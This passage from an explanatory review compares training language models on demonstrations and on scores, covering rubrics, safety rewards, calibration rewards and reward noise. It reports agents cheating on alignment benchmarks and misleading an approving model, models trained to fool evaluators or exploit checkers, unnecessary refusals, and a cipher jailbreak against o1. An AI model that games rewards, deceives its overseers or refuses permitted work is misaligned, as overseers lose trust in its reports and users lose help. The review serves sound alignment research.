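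If only one in 16 million of the model's answers is correct, about 24 of the 174 bits concern correctness. RL would need around 16 million attempts to find one correct answer, while a demonstration provides one immediately. So demonstrations are most valuable for tasks where the model almost always fails, and their advantage shrinks as the model improves.

The number of bits also doesn't measure the resources needed to obtain them. The backflip needed only about 900 bits from a person because the robot could practise easily in a simulator. For a language model, each attempt takes computer time, and each score may require a call to a judge. Even so, a developer can keep using the same scoring function on new answers, whereas a stored answer never changes.

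### Correct answers as targets and as references

*Rubrics as Rewards* offers an unusually direct comparison because it uses expert answers in several ways. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The RL runs used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

| Training method | What the model or judge used | HealthBench score |
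|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| RL with a plain rating | No reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| RL with a reference | A reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL with a model's rubrics | Rubrics written without a reference | 32.0% |
| RL with a model's rubrics | Rubrics written from reference answers | 35.9% |
| RL with physicians' rubrics | Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

The first and third rows come closest to testing this section's question. Imitating expert answers gave 20.4%, while having a judge compare the model's responses with reference answers gave 31.7%, so good answers were much more useful for judging responses than for imitation.

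However, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the final test, so the RL models could have learned to suit that judge, an opportunity the SFT model didn't have. RL also used much more computation. The table doesn't include scores for the untrained model or the expert answers, so it doesn't show whether SFT helped at all, or whether it did badly because the expert answers met few of the test's criteria.

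In the other rows, giving the judge a reference improved on the plain rating by 7.8 points, giving it a rubric written without a reference by 8.1, and giving it a rubric based on the reference by 12. The rubric and the reference seem to provide some of the same help, since using both added less than the sum of their separate effects.

A strong model wasn't essential for writing the rubrics. In the paper's first version, rubrics that Qwen-7B wrote without references led to a score of 31.9%, close to the 32.7% from Qwen-72B, which is ten times larger. GPT-4o's rubrics led to 34.2%. Much of the benefit may come simply from making the judge assess specific points before it gives a score.

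The paper's main medical experiment used a separate set of about 20,000 prompts. In the first version, training with rubrics scored 0.319 and training with a reference answer scored 0.316. This 0.3-point difference is too small to show that rubrics are better. In the HealthBench-trained experiments, two sets of results for what appears to be the same training, with o3-mini's reference-free rubrics, differ by 0.4 points.

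A small gap makes sense because a model wrote these rubrics from the reference answers. Both rewards relied on much the same information, and converting it into criteria added little. For a developer who already has good reference answers, showing them to the judge may be enough. The case for rubrics is stronger when there are no references, or when someone needs to see why an answer got its score. The 4.2-point gap in the table suggests rubrics can sometimes add more, but the paper doesn't establish when.

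The revised version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, published at ICLR 2026, presents the main comparison as a chart and describes the advantage over references as small but consistent. The headline comparison is with plain ratings. The first version reported a relative improvement over them of up to 28% on a 1,000-conversation subset of HealthBench, while the conference abstract reports up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The smaller GPQA-Diamond gain is useful evidence because the test is multiple-choice with known answers, so the result depends much less on a judge's taste. The figures in the table for the different training methods did not change between versions.

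The weakest rubric method in the revised paper's table scores 32.0% and the reference method scores 31.7%, so the paper's further claim that this rubric method significantly beats the reference method is too strong.

Developers can use different kinds of scores for different questions. A study in the survey by Chen and colleagues used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either type of reward alone.

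### Why learning to check can help

Using preference pairs to train a reward model for RL often works better than training on them directly with DPO, even though the reward model adds no new information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that under idealised conditions both methods produce the same policy.

The simplest case shows why. Suppose the reward model has the same structure as a policy, so that its score for an answer is the log-probability that some policy $\pi$ gives it: $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. If RL maximises this reward plus a bonus for varied outputs, the best policy is:

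$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{1} = \pi(y \mid x)$$

RL has only recovered the policy that was already implicit in the reward model. The paper proves a similar result for SFT. Adding the model's own unscored samples as negative examples does not change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not.

In practice, using a reward model worked better. The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to write summaries. For one version, they ran DPO on stored preference pairs. For the other, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the summarising model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions used the same starting model and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage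 points higher across different amounts of data.

The researchers tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so the additional samples probably didn't help just by making the calculation easier. The advantage also remained when all the data came from one model, so it probably didn't come from giving reward models a wider variety of data.

Their preferred explanation is the generation–verification gap, which exists when a good checker is simpler than a good generator. In a maze, checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than choosing the right turn at every point. A reward model can learn the simple checking rule from limited data, and RL then searches for a policy that satisfies it.

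DPO doesn't get this benefit because it expresses the reward through the probabilities of individual tokens. To choose the next word of a summary well, the model has to account for everything it might write afterwards, whereas a reward model scores the finished summary.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when checking is no easier than writing. The researchers tried two such tasks. The first was writing two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning, and the reward model improved the win rate by about 1% at most. The second scored each summary by how many words it shared, in the same order, with a human-written reference. To predict this score, a reward model would have to memorise the references, and a model that had memorised them could write them out itself. The reward model gave no improvement on this task.

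Another result supports the idea that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model as large as the summarising model was only slightly better than a much smaller one at choosing the best of several summaries.

All of these experiments involved summarisation and compared two ways of using preferences. None compared RL with SFT on correct answers, although the paper argues that the same reasoning applies there. It also predicts that the advantage will vanish with enough data, but the experiments didn't use that much.

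### Generalisation and forgetting

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules changed after training. In one, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate a city, using compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "right" in the test.

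| Text-only task with new rules | Before | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, accuracy per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

SFT made the model worse at following the new rules, while RL made it better. One plausible reason is that SFT rewards copying patterns from the stored answers, such as treating a king as 10, even when they no longer fit the instructions. RL also trained only on the old rules, so its scores didn't directly reward adapting to new ones.

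The experiment doesn't fully support the title, though. The model needed some SFT before RL because its early outputs weren't structured enough to score. The SFT data also covered only one version of each rule. More varied demonstrations might have taught the model to read the rule in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT necessarily leads to memorisation.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and measured what happened to the models' older abilities. When RL and SFT reached similar performance on the new task, the RL models had usually forgotten less. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, measured on the new task.

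When a task has many correct answers, many different versions of a model can solve it, some much closer to the original than others. RL starts with answers that the model already gives and makes the successful ones more common, so it tends to find a version close to the original. SFT moves the model towards the stored answers, which could be written completely differently from the model's own.

This advantage seems to come from on-policy data rather than from scores. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL still caused less forgetting than SFT when the model learned only from its successes. In a small image-classification experiment, they also constructed correct labels as close as possible to the original model's predictions. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. A developer worried about forgetting could therefore fine-tune the model on its own correct answers.

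### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL learns from answers that the model already gives, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, this is:

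$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

RL-trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models often did better when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the original model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 3.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model would solve only the first.

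Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers could expand the range of problems a model solved. This fits the information argument, because a demonstration can contain a method that the model would almost never produce by itself.

One reply is that pass@k gives too much credit to guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the RL-trained models kept their lead at large values of $k$.

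Another reply is that the RL runs were too short or covered too few kinds of problem. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, though on some mathematics tests the results resembled those of Yue and colleagues.

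Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to solve the ten-path puzzle once they added easier puzzles, which also counts against the idea that RL can only make existing abilities more reliable. No one had to demonstrate a solution, but the model did need problems it could sometimes solve.

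## How have scores been used to train safe and honest behaviour?

There is rarely only one correct way to give a safe and honest answer. If a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network, a model could decline in one sentence, explain that this would probably be illegal, or offer to help the user set up their own connection. A scoring function can give all three responses high scores and give a low score to one that lectures the user.

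Scoring suits statements of doubt even better, because how confident a model should be depends on how often that particular model gets such questions right. That rate changes during training, so nobody can write the correct confidence into a dataset in advance.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgments about harm with those of a language model. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles, one of which was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

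Training began with supervised fine-tuning. A helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers using a principle, and rewrote them. The rewritten answers became the training data.

The fine-tuned model then generated two responses to each prompt. A judge model received both responses and a randomly chosen principle, and output the probability that each response was better. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used it as the scoring function for RL.

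Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better responses. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new model was also almost never evasive, while the older one often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that".

The comparison gave the new model an advantage. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer refusals that gave reasons, but the older model was trained on human labels from earlier, when workers simply chose the less harmful response, which rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of good behaviour and not from the AI judge.

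With too much training, the model became harsh with users or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. Less extreme labels helped. If the judge gave a response a 60% chance of being better, Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on 0.6 instead of rounding it up to 1. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it gave one response a probability near 100% every time, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

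### Rule-Based Rewards

A principle like "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. OpenAI wanted more control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided a detailed policy into statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". The total reward is:

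$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, $w_i$ is a weight, and $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that statement $i$ is true. The judge answers "yes" or "no", and its probabilities for those two words give $\phi_i$.

The statements that should be true of a response depend on the request. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions, the best response apologises briefly and declines. A response that declines but calls the request reprehensible ranks lower, and one that gives instructions ranks lowest. For a harmless programming question such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a refusal ranks lowest.

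Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then chose weights that made the total reward rank these responses correctly. People had to label only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the judge's instructions. The judge also had to be a strong model, since the largest one they tried was right about 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

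The researchers compared the method with training on human safety ratings. Team members assessed responses to 353 prompts, 283 that should be answered and 70 that should be refused. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

| Training data or reward | Safe responses | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
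| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

This test wasn't demanding, since a model trained without safety data scored 95.8. The safety percentages appear to cover all 353 prompts, most of which were harmless. On 790 unsafe requests from real chatbot users, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 85.7% of responses from the model without safety data as safe, compared with 95.2% for rule-based rewards and 98.8% for human ratings. Rule-based rewards therefore led to slightly less safe responses than human ratings, but far fewer unnecessary refusals.

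The human ratings also caused problems that were hard to correct. In an early run, the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals, so the model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test and got a perfect safety score. Some raters also preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help people elsewhere. Fixing such ratings often means collecting new ones, while a developer can edit a rule and refit the weights in minutes.

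### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards use written rules to produce scores, but the trained model has to infer the rules from those scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught written rules directly to its o1 model.

OpenAI gave a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety specification, and the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A judge that could see the specification filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the specification from the inputs and ran SFT on the remaining examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. During RL, the model saw only the request, while the same judge scored its responses and could still see the specification.

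In one test, a user wrote to o1 in a simple cipher and told it not to reveal the decoded message. The message asked how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message and recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and it refused.

In OpenAI's comparison, o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at balancing resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) with answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. The models also differ in reasoning ability and other training, so the result doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

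### Scoring the output instead of the request

Training a model to either answer or refuse works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise but refused when it began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

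For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward based on what the response contains. One reward model gives a safety score $s$, from 0 for a serious policy violation to 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, which includes indirect help such as a safe alternative. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

With some invented scores, four responses to the fireworks question might compare like this:

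| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculations | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with a few specific figures | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Refusal to give figures, with safety standards and an offer of other help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

GPT-5's actual answer was like the one in the last row. It withheld the figures, named the relevant fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

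If the reward were the average of the two scores, the full calculations would receive 0.50, almost as much as the bare refusal's 0.55. Multiplying the scores ensures that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, though helpfulness can still make up for a mild one. A complete answer with a safety score of 0.8 would receive 0.8, more than any response in the table.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, changing only the safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, assessed responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

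| Model | Safety training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

Comparing the experimental models is a better test than comparing o3 with GPT-5, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. The experimental models differed little in safety, and most of the gain was in helpfulness.

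A similar pattern appeared in an automated assessment of about 9,000 prompts. On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so the training directly taught the behaviour that the scale measures. The human preferences are better evidence that the responses improved.

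The new training also seems to make failures less serious. An automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The experimental model did get slightly worse at handling malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

### Safety rewards in 2026

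Newer scoring functions still score safety and helpfulness separately. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a harmful request earns 1.5 points. For a sensitive but acceptable request, a safe response earns 0.5 points and answering adds 1 more, so an unnecessary refusal earns only a third of the points. The model can look up safety rules while it works. Some models had invented rules and presented them as ones they had looked up, so responses that do this get zero.

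*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), from November, uses a judge's probability of "yes" as the reward, much as Mu and colleagues did. The judge is told that a refusal is never harmful, so a model could get a perfect score on harm by refusing everything. One version of the reward counters this by adding a question about helpfulness. On 300 pairs of responses with known preferences, the judge's answer to that question favoured the preferred response 77% of the time.

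Changing the written policy normally requires a new reward model. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids this by including the policy in the reward model's input. The score is also graded, so it can distinguish a borderline response from a severe violation.

*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the whole series of actions taken by an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps. An unfinished attempt gets −0.5, and a finished one loses 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. Without this deduction, the model could satisfy the safety criteria by leaving out its reasoning.

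### A reward for accurate confidence

If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, saying "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A model trained this way maximises its expected score by always guessing, and gains nothing by expressing uncertainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to fix this. Each input is a question with a reference answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets $c$ to 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The reward is:

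$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and is common in forecasting. The value of $c$ shows only whether the answer was right, not how confident the model should have been, but the model still gets the highest score on average by reporting its confidence honestly.

To see why, suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The reward is $1 - (1-q)^2$ if it is correct and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, so the average is:

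$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The confidence $q$ appears only in the last term, which is a penalty that disappears when $q = p$. With $p$ = 0.6, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
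| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, which increases with $p$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. This incentive depends on the $c$ at the start of the formula. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average.

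Some penalties for bad confidence estimates can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Logarithmic loss, another common choice, gives a reward of $c + c \log q + (1-c)\log(1-q)$. For any given answer, the model still maximises its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. But with $p$ = 0.6, an honest answer averages about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. A larger reward for correctness would fix this case, but no finite reward is large enough for every value of $p$, because logarithmic loss has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

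### Does the calibration reward work?

Damani and colleagues tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.10 means confidence was off by about 10 percentage points on average.

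| Method | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness is an easy baseline to beat because it was never trained to state its confidence. The separate confidence model is a harder one, since Damani and colleagues trained it to predict which answers were correct. The calibration reward did slightly better than the confidence model without needing another large model. On mathematics, the two tied with an error of 0.10.

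The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the model rewarded only for correctness received the same instructions, its error fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of just 0.09 even without the analysis.

An error of 0.21 on other tests is still large. On unfamiliar tasks, the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question. Starting the mathematics model with SFT on another model's discussions of uncertainty reduced its error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026), from October, combines the same correctness and Brier terms with confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

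### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer may prefer a model that declines to answer when unsure. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 50%. If abstaining scored $a$ instead of 0, the threshold would be $(1+a)/2$, so a reward of 0.4 for abstaining would require 70% confidence.

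In the *TruthRL* experiments, rewarding only correctness soon reduced abstentions to almost zero, while the three-level reward preserved them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The three-level reward can also teach a model to abstain on every question, as *KARL* (2026) points out. Suppose a weak model gives three wrong answers to a question and abstains once. GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If this happens often enough early in training, the model starts to abstain every time, and it then stops learning because all its scores are equal.

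### Scoring a confession separately

Honesty about past behaviour can also have its own score. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write a "confession" after some tasks, stating whether it had followed its instructions and policies. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, this happened in 25% of the training.

The confession's reward depends only on its honesty. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the OpenAI researchers compare this arrangement to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its original behaviour. If confessing reduced the task reward, training would encourage the model to hide what it had done.

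eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that the model broke the rules and then failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases, averaged across the tests. That percentage depends partly on how often the model misbehaved in the first place. OpenAI found that failures to confess were more likely when the model was confused than when it had broken the rules on purpose. A reward for honesty can't make a model report a mistake it doesn't know about.

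### AI agents that search for training methods

Scores can also guide the choice of training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe how AI agents tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. The process resembles training on input-evaluation pairs, except that the output is an entire trained model. The input is a description of the failure, and the scoring function is a set of three to five safety benchmarks.

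For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again. The agents could read each other's results, but they never saw the test questions and couldn't use a stronger model to write training data.

Each benchmark's score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

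$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The total was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that achieved 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05 on three benchmarks would score 0.20, compared with an ordinary average of 0.28. If it made no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its total would be zero.

Most of the methods used SFT (56%) or preference pairs (28%), and the 30-minute limit meant that few used RL. The study therefore gives more evidence about using scores to choose a training method than about training on them directly.

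In a separate test on sycophancy, the best method limited to SFT closed 6.0% of the gap. Adding a loss that trains the model to match the token probabilities of a less sycophantic version of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%.

### Did the improvements transfer?

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden for each failure. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection (following instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs), but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception.

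Using several benchmarks was important. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

A single benchmark can also reward a model for refusing more. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for unnecessary refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. When agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method got 48.0 but failed the refusal check, and the best method that passed got 21.6.

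The main experiments also included a check on general abilities, but it was not very strict. Scores on IFEval, the test of following instructions, fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drops.

The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures that 28 experienced safety researchers worked on. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

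In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best dataset had around 2,400 examples and brought the early model's Petri alignment score to 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

### Did the agents cheat?

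A monitoring model read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted essentially the same method to try for a better score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category.

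Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. The monitor could have missed better-hidden cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

When research is harder to score, mistakes could be a bigger problem than cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this risk by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure.

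## What happens when the scoring function is wrong?

Training on scores favours whichever policy gets the highest average score. If errors in the training data give higher scores to a policy that deceives its users than to any honest policy, training will favour the deceptive one. Making an AI system safe therefore depends partly on the quality of its training data.

Scoring errors that occur because a task is too hard for people to judge are especially worrying. They reward a model for fooling its evaluators, and they become more common as models become more capable. Ordinary errors, such as a rater misreading the instructions or a wrong entry in an answer key, could do just as much damage. How to prevent them depends on how much data the training needs. A developer with a million examples has to delegate the work and check samples, while one with a thousand could examine every example closely.

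Even if every training score were correct, a model could still learn the wrong behavior, because many policies can earn the same scores in training and behave differently on new inputs. Suppose one model admits all its mistakes and another admits only those a grader could discover. If the training data contains only discoverable mistakes, both get full marks.

The scores don't have to be perfect. Errors matter most when they change which policy scores highest, and some kinds of error do this much more easily than others.

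### Random errors

A scoring function that returns 1 or 0 can make two kinds of error. A false positive gives 1 to a wrong answer, and a false negative gives 0 to a correct one. If these errors happen at random with rates FP and FN, correct answers score 1 − FN on average and wrong answers score FP. The difference is called Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{FN} - \text{FP}$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a $J$ of 0. If a checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5. Correct answers still score higher on average, but by half as much as they would with a perfect checker.

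Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO in a simplified model of training. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores and $\eta$ the learning rate. Then $p$ changes at this speed:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if $J$ is above zero and more common if it is below zero. With $p$ = 0.5 and the checker in the example, $J/\sigma$ is about 1, compared with 2 for a perfect checker, so the model learns half as fast. Rad and colleagues say that this noise affects the "rate, not fate" of training because the model still reaches the same result eventually.

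One experiment tested the theory by corrupting the test results while training a small model to write Python. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But real training stops at some point, and a model that learns slowly may not have caught up by then. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So $J$ doesn't fully determine the result, even when the errors are random.

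Other models have tolerated a surprising amount of noise. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

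The good results for Qwen models warrant some caution. Completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test during its initial training. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

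### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about noise. It tests answer keys that contain a model's own wrong answers, which are not random. If a model often forgets to carry a digit, a key made from its mistakes will reward that habit on many questions. Reversing the reward, by contrast, accepts every wrong answer to a question, and those answers needn't have anything in common.

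Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of wrong keys rose. The average loss across five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%. The second loss seems oddly small, given that every key was wrong. Much of the improvement on these benchmarks may come from learning the expected answer format, which doesn't require correct keys.

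Wrong answer keys are common. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that developers can often fix a faulty checker through engineering, while annotation errors in large datasets persist. In a sample of questions about writing database queries, 62% had annotation errors. Mislabelled data can also distort research on noise. In one set of supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were correct.

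### Errors that a model can exploit

The most dangerous errors are false positives that a model can learn to cause. Suppose a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word, and the model uses that word in one answer out of 1,000. The checker is right at least 99.9% of the time at the start, so $J$ is almost 1. But if the model learns to use the word in every answer, it can get full marks without solving anything.

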